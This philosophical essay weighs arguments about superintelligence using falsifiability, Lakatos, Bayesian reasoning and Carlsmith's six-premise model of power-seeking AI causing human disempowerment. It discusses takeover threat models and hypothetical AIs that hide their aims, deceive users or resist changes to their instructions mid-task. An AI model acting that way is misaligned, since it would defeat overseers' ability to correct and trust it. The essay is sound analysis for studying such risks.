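Newton's theory of gravity was broad and simple, and physicists were right to count both in its favour. The same law described falling apples, the moon's orbit and the tides, and it could have failed for any of them. Breadth counts as evidence when each new case is another chance for the theory to be wrong. It counts for much less if someone chose the cases because they fitted, or if the theory would have fitted any outcome.

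Simplicity can help because a theory with few adjustable parts can fit fewer outcomes. Suppose one theory predicts that a die will land on six, and another allows all six numbers equally. If the die lands on six, the likelihood ratio is 6 in favour of the first theory. Any other number would have refuted it. Because the second theory is compatible with every throw, it can never gain much support from a single one.

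### A utopian story that explains everything

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's hopeful theory about superintelligence is also a very long story. As Fisher and Severini describe it, his "Law of Accelerating Returns" starts from progress in computer chips. Any one technology grows exponentially and then levels off, but its successor grows faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil extends this curve back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and traces it through the origin of life, brains and human tools. He predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, and that intelligence will then spread from Earth and fill the universe. He calls the process "the ultimate story of our world".

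Engineers can measure the computing trends, but the longer curve depends on which events someone chooses as milestones. Most people can name more important events from the past thousand years than from any thousand years of the Stone Age, so the gaps on almost anyone's list would shrink towards the present. The law is also hard to refute with a slowdown, because it predicts that individual technologies will level off, and a defender can always say that the next technology is coming.

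The date in the 2040s is more definite and could turn out wrong. But even if powerful machines arrived on time, that wouldn't confirm the happy ending. The merger and the spread through space are further events, and either might not happen. An exponential curve also can't show whether people would enjoy the result.

In 1904, long before Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams derived a similar "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and he later applied it to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His example shows that a person can feel they have discovered the direction of history and be wrong. It doesn't refute Kurzweil, who has much better data on computing than Adams had on thought.

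### "It is all hype"

Sceptics also have an all-purpose explanation, that talk of superintelligence is hype. The word is vague, and *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became famous, notes that researchers have hardly developed hype as a scientific concept.

Anthropic warned that humanity might lose control of AI, and Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* called the resulting coverage free marketing. The company later described its Mythos model but held back its release. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that Anthropic did this to build excitement about an unfinished product before selling shares to the public. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) explains the fear of extinction as an "ideological distraction" inflated by a financial bubble.

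Any of these accounts could be right about its own case, but together they leave very little that could count against the general theory. The theory can explain releasing a model as selling a product and withholding it as advertising. Evidence that the technology companies are sincere wouldn't count against it either, because Ball writes that they now seem to believe their own myth.

A narrower claim about hype can be tested. If Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do, outside testers with access to the model should find it weaker than the company said. El Louadi sees diminishing returns in the yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks. A fairer test would use an exam that is still hard for the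 best models.

Some critics of the AI industry also object to the hype explanation. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but argues that calling everything hype "falls woefully short" as an explanation. A critic who dismisses AI as a fraud may overlook what it is already doing to people's jobs. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats the question of who benefits from the belief in AGI as more fundamental than whether AGI is coming. Who benefits is a good question about power, but people deciding how to prepare for AGI need to know whether it is coming.

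### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Some sceptics go further and compare the belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. In the *MIT Technology Review* article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". According to Heaven, the belief resembles a conspiracy theory because it is flexible enough to survive when things don't go as planned, promises a better future to those who grasp a hidden truth, and offers salvation from the world's troubles.

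An obvious objection to Heaven's comparison is that belief in AGI doesn't involve a conspiracy. In *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (The Skeptic, 2026), Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of events by a secret plot of powerful people with malevolent aims. Believers in AGI don't need a secret plot, since the companies say openly that they are trying to build it. But Heaven is comparing how people hold the two kinds of belief, so a definition doesn't fully answer the charge.

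A stronger reply is that belief in AGI can rest on measured progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely, and nobody had to uncover a hidden truth to see it. Missed dates show that some believers are bad at forecasting dates, but they don't show that AGI is impossible. If it is impossible, AI should stop improving well short of human ability at some kinds of mental work, and a sceptic could name them in advance.

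By Dow's definition, some suspicions about the industry are closer to conspiracy theories than the belief in AGI is. One is that companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that people will depend on a basic income from the state. Dow also criticizes President Trump, who, without offering evidence of a plot, called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China.

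Dow adds that conspiracy theories can be true, because organizations sometimes hide damaging information and coordinate in secret. They become a problem when believers dismiss contrary evidence or treat it as further proof. So Heaven's comparison, like the comparison with religion, fits only some believers, such as those who become more confident that AGI is near each time a predicted date passes without it. A sceptic who dismisses each new AI success as skilful marketing has the same problem.

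### What detailed scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but shouldn't be the main way of estimating its probability. They also pointed out that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one between 3% and 12%, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

The same goes for AI. A reader can't check "This could end badly", but parts of a scenario with dates and mechanisms can turn out wrong within months, which is a good reason to write one. Writing one also forces the writer to explain how each step leads to the next. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their understanding when they tried to write explanations of this kind.

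But a detail tests a theory only if the theory depends on it. Suppose a scenario predicts that an AI will hide its aims until it is strong enough to win, and also that it will build its first factories on the prairies. If the factories went up in a desert instead, the author could change the location and keep the ending, so the location doesn't test the theory. But if AI systems kept revealing their aims while they were still weak, the ending would be harder to defend. Authors could make their scenarios much more useful by marking the details that the ending depends on.

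Readers can protect themselves by writing down a probability for the bare outcome before they read the story. Afterwards, they can try to explain how the same beginning might end differently. If their probability has still gone up, they should be able to say what they learned. A plausible route they had overlooked is a good reason to change an estimate, but being able to picture the drones clearly isn't.

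## Whether being untestable counts against a claim

Being untestable doesn't make a claim less likely to be true, though people often treat it as a reason to think the claim is false. If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, because any observation that counted against one would count in favour of the other. So if being untestable made a claim less probable, it would have to make the denial less probable too, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

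A claim can be refutable even when its opposite is not. The arrival of superintelligence would refute "superintelligence will never arrive", but no amount of waiting could refute "superintelligence will arrive some day". Requiring claims to be refutable therefore favours the first, and requiring them to be provable favours the second, regardless of which is more likely. Philosophers have nevertheless identified several disadvantages of untestable claims.

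### Popper: unscientific claims can be true

Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from pseudo-science, not to test whether a claim is true. Popper (1957) writes in *Science* that he sought this distinction "knowing very well that science often errs" and that pseudo-science sometimes hits on the truth. In 1919 few of his fellow students believed Einstein's theory of gravitation, though the eclipse results thrilled them. The theory impressed Popper because observations could have refuted it. He also thought that Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler had noticed important things, which a testable psychology might one day take up.

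An irrefutable theory gains no support from its apparent successes. Popper once described a child to Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler analysed the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Adler's theory could have explained any child's behaviour, so none of the thousand cases had tested it. Under Bayes' rule, each case had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so Adler should have been no surer of his theory after the last case than before the first, though it might still have been right.

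The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses the word "vulgopopperianism" for a common misuse of Popper. He compares the hypothesis that superintelligence is too hard for people to build by 2100 with the hypothesis that they could build it by then if progress continued unhindered. A vulgopopperian who dislikes the second hypothesis treats superintelligence like a black swan, and assumes there will be none until somebody produces one. Häggström says two of his colleagues argued this way at a seminar in Gothenburg.

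The same trick works in reverse. If superintelligence is unattainable, some obstacle must prevent it, so an opponent could call it attainable until somebody finds that obstacle. Häggström concludes that neither side should carry the whole burden of proof. This seems right, though sharing the burden doesn't make the two positions equally likely.

Decisions can require a different standard of proof from beliefs. A regulator may refuse to license a drug until its maker shows it is safe, without believing that the drug is probably harmful. A pessimist can likewise demand proof of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence, but the lack of proof doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely.

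One of the colleagues compared the fear of superintelligence to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had strong arguments against the black hole and that nobody had anything similar for superintelligence. Cosmic rays have been hitting dense stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, and the stars are still there, so physicists could gather good evidence about the disaster without risking it.

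### Lakatos: new predictions or only repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict for real science. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he points out that scientists rarely abandon a theory just because a fact contradicts it. They work within a research programme, a series of theories with a "hard core" of ideas that supporters won't give up. When a prediction fails, they adjust the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. Newton's followers protected his laws this way when they postulated Neptune, and Lakatos saw nothing wrong with it.

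According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos considered a research programme progressive if each new version predicts new facts and some of these predictions come true. He considered it degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as new only if neither rival programmes nor common opinion already gave reason to expect it.

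Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet he had observed in 1682 would return around 1758. Lakatos overstates how exact the forecast was, but the comet did appear on Christmas Day 1758, after both men had died. Marxists, by contrast, predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrialized society. It came in Russia instead, and they explained why afterwards. Lakatos complained that their programme was always "running fast to catch up" with the facts.

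By this standard, a programme can be bad science even if all its claims are falsifiable. For example, someone who predicts every January that AGI will arrive by December makes a testable claim each year.

Many theories of AI risk hold that training gives AI systems aims nobody intended, and that a capable enough system will pursue those aims against people's wishes. Cases of AI systems cheating are only weak support for this idea, because its opponents expected cheating too. A better prediction for its supporters to make is that more capable models will more often resist changes to their instructions in the middle of a long task, even if nobody trained them to persist. Optimists who trust developers to fix such faults should expect less resistance. If researchers measured an increase, the idea's supporters would have correctly predicted something new that these optimists did not expect.

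If resistance declined instead, supporters could reasonably say that it appears only above a certain level of ability, provided they named the level. If models kept passing that level and supporters kept raising it, the programme would be degenerating. The timing of a prediction also matters. El Louadi compares recent events with a chain that starts with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and ends with a superintelligence whose aims are lethal. If no explosion happened between 2023 and 2025, that is a failed prediction only for versions of the theory that expected one by then.

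Sceptics also have a programme, whose core might be that a system trained to predict text can only recombine what it has read. When such a system solves a problem that sceptics thought was beyond it, they often reply that the answer was in its training data. This is a good adjustment because it makes a prediction anyone can check, which is that the system should do much worse on equally hard problems written after its training ended. If it does, the sceptics have found something that the system's admirers didn't expect. If it does just as well, and the sceptics say only that the new problems must have resembled old ones, they are just patching their programme.

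A sceptic can't escape tests altogether by putting "machines will never truly understand" in the hard core. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) makes this point about theories of consciousness, noting that Lakatos still needed tests to tell progress from degeneration. Suppose a theory classifies systems as conscious or not based only on their inner workings, regardless of their behaviour. Researchers could then imagine replacing a system with one that behaves identically but gets the opposite verdict. The behaviour they use to check the theory would be the same in both cases, so at least one verdict would have to fail the check. A theory of understanding that ignored behaviour would have the same problem.

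The main weakness of Lakatos's standard is its lack of a deadline. He said that a new programme may need decades before it succeeds. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) concludes that the state of a programme becomes really clear only in retrospect. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) adds that scientists could defend either leaving a struggling programme or staying with it, so the standard may be more useful to historians than to scientists. But Lakatos did ask those who stay to keep the record public, which would let anyone count how often the supporters of a theory about AI predicted something and how often they explained it afterwards.

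### What vagueness costs

Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between predicting a result and accommodating it. Suppose researchers are about to measure how often a new model deceives its users, compared with the previous model. The rate could fall sharply, fall slightly, stay the same, rise slightly or rise sharply. A precise theory might give a probability of 0.8 to a sharp rise and 0.05 to each of the other outcomes, while a vague theory gives 0.2 to each of the five.

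If the rate rises sharply, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, which multiplies the sharp theory's odds by 4. After any other outcome, the ratio is 0.05/0.2, which divides them by 4. If the sharp theory has the probabilities right, it should succeed in about four tests out of five, and four successes with one failure multiply its odds by 64. If all five outcomes are equally likely, it should succeed in about one test out of five, and one success with four failures divides its odds by 64.

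The vague theory gains on a rival only when the rival's prediction fails. Suppose five sharp theories each favour a different outcome, and all six theories start out equally probable, at about 17% each. Whatever the outcome, the sharp theory that favoured it rises to 67%, the other four fall to about 4% each, and the vague theory stays at 17%. If a second, independent test has the same outcome, the successful theory rises to 93% and the vague one falls to 6%.

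People with vague theories often try to avoid this disadvantage by talking as if their theory had made a precise prediction. After a sharp rise they say they expected it, but they would have said the same after a sharp fall. The probabilities of the five outcomes have to add up to 1, so no theory can have given 0.8 to each of them.

Vagueness doesn't make a claim improbable before any evidence comes in, since adding detail can never make a claim more probable. Popper wrote that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is", but he was praising bold theories for their boldness, not saying they are more likely to be true. Vagueness counts against a claim only once there are results to compare it with, so a vague claim about life after superintelligence is at no disadvantage to a precise one until there is a superintelligence to observe.

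*The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (Rovelli, 2016) applies the same reasoning to string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces. String theorists had expected the Large Hadron Collider to find certain new particles, and it didn't. They can adjust the theory to fit this result, so it doesn't refute the theory in Popper's sense, but by conservation of expected evidence it must still make the theory less probable. Rovelli, a physicist who works on a rival theory, was amazed that the prominent string theorist Joe Polchinski still gave string theory a 98.5% probability of being correct.

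### Dawid: support without a direct test

Polchinski's confidence can't have come from experiments, because the clearest signs of string theory should appear only at energies far beyond any accelerator. The philosopher Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three arguments that can justify some trust in a theory before anyone can test it:

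- **No alternatives:** scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and haven't found one.
- **Track record:** similar theories in the same field have usually turned out to be right when scientists tested them.
- **Unexpected explanations:** a theory that scientists developed for one problem turns out to solve others.

Dawid takes all three as signs that few rival theories are possible. The fewer there are, the more likely scientists are to have already found the right one. He excludes arguments from a theory's beauty or a physicist's gut feeling, because nobody can measure them and they don't involve observing the world.

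Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search for rivals makes a theory more probable under fairly weak assumptions. They assume, for example, that having more possible rivals never makes a rival harder to find or the existing theory more likely to be right. The number of possible rivals may be infinite, as long as nobody is certain that it is. But the proof doesn't establish how much more probable the theory becomes.

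Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many. It has a 90% chance of being right if it has none and a 20% chance if it has many, so its overall chance is 55%. If there are many rivals, a long search has a 50% chance of finding one. When the search finds nothing, the theory's probability rises to 67%. But if the problem is so hard that the search had only a 5% chance of finding a rival, the probability rises only to 56%, because the failed search mostly reflects how hard the problem is.

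Dawid therefore doesn't think the argument is strong on its own. It is stronger when a field's earlier theories kept passing their tests, because difficulty or a lack of cleverness can't explain that success. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously for years before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Even so, he says support of this kind has never been conclusive in any science.

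His critics doubt that it is even strong. Rovelli argues that any theory lacks alternatives if you make enough assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, the rival theory he works on, also call their theory the only game in town, because they start from different assumptions. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) points out that careful scientists usually claim only to have the best available theory, and recommends developing more rivals. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof can't convince anyone who didn't already accept that a theory can be supported without empirical tests.

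Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that the support may exist but argues that the proof can't guarantee more than a negligible amount of it. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field. The argument therefore depends heavily on the field's record, which critics also dispute. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls general relativity an awkward precedent, because Einstein checked his ideas against Mercury's orbit as he developed them, and alternatives were in circulation at the time.

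People arguing about superintelligence often treat the failure to find something as evidence that it doesn't exist. A pessimist may say that nobody has found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, so there probably isn't one. An optimist may say that nobody has proved control impossible, and a sceptic that nobody has explained how computation could produce understanding. Each failed search is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. For most of the field's history, very few people worked on controlling superintelligence, and none of them had one to study, so they would probably have failed so far whether or not a solution exists.

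Theories about superintelligence also have no track record. Nobody has ever tested one on a superintelligence, so nobody knows how often they are right. Dawid and colleagues think philosophy has the same problem, so nobody there can measure how strongly a lack of alternatives supports a theory.

If a theory correctly predicts how today's chatbots behave, that is a reason to trust it about chatbots, but a much weaker reason to trust it about superintelligence. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) discusses a similar problem with "naturalness", roughly the idea that a good physical theory shouldn't depend on finely tuned numbers. It argues that the idea's past successes support only the version that was already well grounded, not the disputed one.

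There are also many alternatives. A scientific barrier might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, governments might ban it, or a superintelligence might have harmless aims. There may also be possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates whether AI systems are conscious by combining the verdicts of many theories, describes its list of theories as incomplete and discusses reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X". Anyone who compares detailed stories about superintelligence should likewise reserve some probability for outcomes that none of the stories describe.

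### Whether concern requires a blueprint

In a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said there was "no rational basis for concern" that AI would become smarter than people. She argued that anyone who predicts this is likely by 2030 is assuming that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than us. She said nobody can specify exactly which operations this would require, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. She concluded that the idea is purely speculative and that we shouldn't worry about scenarios that depend on it.

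Häggström (2026), a researcher at the same institute, published a reply on 7 November 2026, *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Häggström objects that the only fact about superhuman AI in this argument is that nobody has built it yet, so the argument would rule out concern about any future technology. Economists' growth forecasts would have no rational basis, since they count on inventions that nobody has made. The letter about nuclear weapons that Einstein and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 would have had no rational basis either. The physicist Ernest Rutherford would have been justified in dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, although Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

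Häggström's reply works against Hattiangadi's argument as she stated it. She had asked for the exact operations, and nobody in 1939 could have given exact instructions for building a bomb. She could answer that the bomb and economic growth are different cases, because by August 1939 physicists had split uranium and knew that it gave off neutrons, and economists can extrapolate from a long record of growth. But that would be a new argument, and if a known mechanism or a long trend is enough, she has to examine the evidence about AI, such as how quickly it has improved and how much AI research it can do. Häggström recommends this and points to technical studies of self-improving AI.

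Her argument also has a weakness specific to AI. Because developers train language models instead of programming each step, they could build models that recognize sarcasm without being able to list the operations in advance. And even people who know how to build something may not have built it yet for lack of money, time or materials.

The argument can also be reversed. Nobody can say exactly which operations will always be beyond a machine, so by the same standard there would be no rational basis for confidence that people will stay ahead. Häggström used this reversal against the vulgopopperians.

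None of this shows that superintelligence is likely by 2030, and Häggström doesn't claim that it does. Hattiangadi may still be right that particular forecasts for 2030 are baseless, depending on the evidence behind each one. Rejecting her argument also doesn't commit anyone to worrying about every machine they can imagine. There is more reason to worry about superintelligence than about a time machine, for example, because partly working AI systems already exist and get better every year.

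## Breaking an argument into steps and checking each one

Claims about superintelligence usually combine several smaller claims. "AI will take over" implies that someone builds an AI capable of it, that this AI pursues something its makers didn't intend, and that nobody stops it in time. There may already be evidence for one of these but not for the others. A reader who writes them out as premises can mark those that present-day evidence bears on, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get that of the whole claim.

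Each probability has to assume that the earlier premises are true. For three premises:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

If you have a 50% chance of catching a train, and a 90% chance of reaching a wedding on time if you catch it, your chance of doing both is 45%. The 90% assumes you catch the train, so it would be wrong to replace it with your overall chance of being on time, which includes the possibility that you miss it.

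### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this procedure to the fear that AI systems will take power from people. Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used six premises about the period before 2070:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
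2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
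6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joe Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and his lowest and highest plausible inputs gave 1% and 40%. He also considered the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, for example if a company deployed a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%.

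Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many of his readers should live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. We can check some premises sooner, by comparing existing AI systems with the abilities listed under Timelines and by looking at what companies are building to judge Incentives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can test in a laboratory. Evidence for High-impact failures would come from the cost of accidents, but only the event itself could confirm Disempowerment. Catastrophe depends largely on values, so no measurement would settle it.

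Progress in AI since 2021 has made 65% look low for Timelines. Raising it to 100% without changing the other numbers brings the product to about 8%. But the other numbers may have to change too, since someone who expects powerful AI sooner may also expect less time to make it safe.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities for the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002%, and Soares's was more than 77%, over three million times higher. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares the superforecasters' estimates with Carlsmith's original ones and with those of two reviewers, Thorstad and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

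| Premise | Original report, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
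| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree about Timelines, so debating when powerful AI will arrive would do little to resolve their disagreement. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on Alignment difficulty and 190 on Disempowerment. The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith had and the last three much less likely. They expected safe systems to be hard to build, but also expected people to prevent or contain the damage.

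The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their answers on the six premises. Medians from different people don't have to multiply to the median overall estimate, but some individuals' answers were inconsistent too. One superforecaster's initial answers multiply to about 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. Either some of those answers were wrong or the forecaster was counting routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

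These results didn't change Carlsmith's view much. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He also saw Catastrophe as mostly a question of ethics, on which he felt less need to defer. But he accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him somewhat less confident, since higher ones would have made him more so.

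### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. He won the nomination.

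Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. An entry on LessWrong, *multiple stage fallacy*, accepts that 2% may have been a reasonable estimate in August. The clearer mistake was to think that a Trump who had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at the next. The entry describes three ways in which a long list of stages can make a probability too low:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
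- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages keeps shrinking the product.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can give a result that is far too low if the estimate for each step doesn't fully account for the steps before it. Suppose three safeguards stand between a dangerous AI and a catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that the institutions running them are competent. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if the institutions are competent and a 90% chance if they aren't. Each safeguard's overall chance of failing is therefore 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But one failure makes incompetence more likely, so the second safeguard has an 82% chance of failing if the first fails, and the third has an 89% chance if the first two fail. The chance that all three fail is therefore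 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

Soares criticizes Carlsmith's approach in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who gives each premise 50% ends up at 25%, without knowing anything more than the person who assessed six steps and ended up at 1.6%.

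Carlsmith had anticipated part of this problem. An appendix to his report merges the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reaches about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to his earlier numbers. In reply to Soares, he argued that some events require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Splitting such an event into steps is correct, but it takes skill to find steps that could turn out differently from one another. He had some sympathy for Soares's point that an AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to disempower humanity, which would make 40% too low for the Disempowerment premise.

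The multiplication rule is a theorem, and using it helps people avoid the conjunction fallacy. So calling an argument a "multiple-stage fallacy" is a valid objection only if the critic says which probability is too low or which route to the conclusion the list leaves out.

### What survival requires

A pessimist can also list the things that have to go right. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers address it seriously and competently. Cautious-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He doesn't endorse those numbers, but uses them to show how much the estimate depends on which side has to supply the list.

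Carlsmith replied that the probability of needing all three things "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". If humanity has a 40% chance of surviving even when at least one of them is missing, the calculation becomes:

$$0.225 + 0.775 \times 0.4 = 0.535$$

The chance of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 46.5%, with the same estimates for all three conditions. Carlsmith's list has the opposite gap, since it leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of his premises were false.

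Turning Carlsmith's list around doesn't help either. He also wrote it as six ways to avoid catastrophe and got 95%, but Soares pointed out that any one of the six is enough for survival. A person who gives each of them 50% will get a 63/64, or 98%, chance of survival, because the calculation still multiplies six 50% probabilities, which is also why the original list gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe.

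*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives a much longer list of things that must go right, including enough time, a workable plan for using the first powerful systems, and organizations that can tell real safety solutions from fake ones. Soares concedes that these are correlated, because a civilization able to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Humanity's chance is therefore better than the product of the separate probabilities, and adding more problems can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about how competent people will be.

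Extinction also requires many steps. In the stages that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, people have to fail to stop the harm, then fail to survive it and recover. Blocking an essential step closes one route to extinction, but others may remain open.

The underlying disagreement is about what happens if people do nothing unusually clever or unusually foolish. Soares thinks they lose control, so he looks for what would save them. Many of his critics think people cope, so they look for everything that would have to go wrong. Choosing one of these ways to break down the argument doesn't show which outcome to expect by default.

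Harms, a researcher at MIRI, criticizes an estimate by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger listed five ways humanity could avoid catastrophe and gave each a probability: 10% that nobody builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do if ordinary training fails, 60% that people catch the danger and shut it down, and 20% that the AI can't defeat them anyway. Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and wrote that he was conditioning each estimate on the earlier ones failing. Harms thinks he still didn't adjust his estimates enough, and shows that the same mistake can also make catastrophe look too likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, its chance of surviving all hundred is only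 37%. But people who had lived safely beside a superintelligence for sixty years would have good reason to put their chance of surviving the next year above 99%.

Promises of abundance also depend on several steps. Someone has to build a superintelligence, keep it under control, use it to make goods cheaply, find enough energy and materials, and share the results. An optimist who gives each of these five steps an 80% chance should give the whole promise only about 33%, if the steps are independent. The figure should be higher if the same competence would help at several steps.

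A forecaster can catch much of this by estimating the probability of a bad outcome directly, then from a list of things that must go wrong for it to happen, and then from a list of things that must go right to avoid it. If the estimates are 30%, 2% and 80%, averaging them before finding out which step caused the gap would be a mistake.

### Testing one premise

Many arguments about superintelligence assume an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the assumption of accelerating growth.

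He starts by showing how strong the assumption is. Ordinary exponential growth may not be fast enough. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model that Bostrom describes, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Growth that approaches infinity by a fixed date is called hyperbolic. A hyperbolic model can fit past data well and then stop fitting. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

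Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of eighteen. He concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must provide very strong evidence.

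The best reply to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find is that AI could also increase the amount of research. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore took, on average, about 15% more research than the one before. If better AI speeds up AI research by more than that, progress accelerates.

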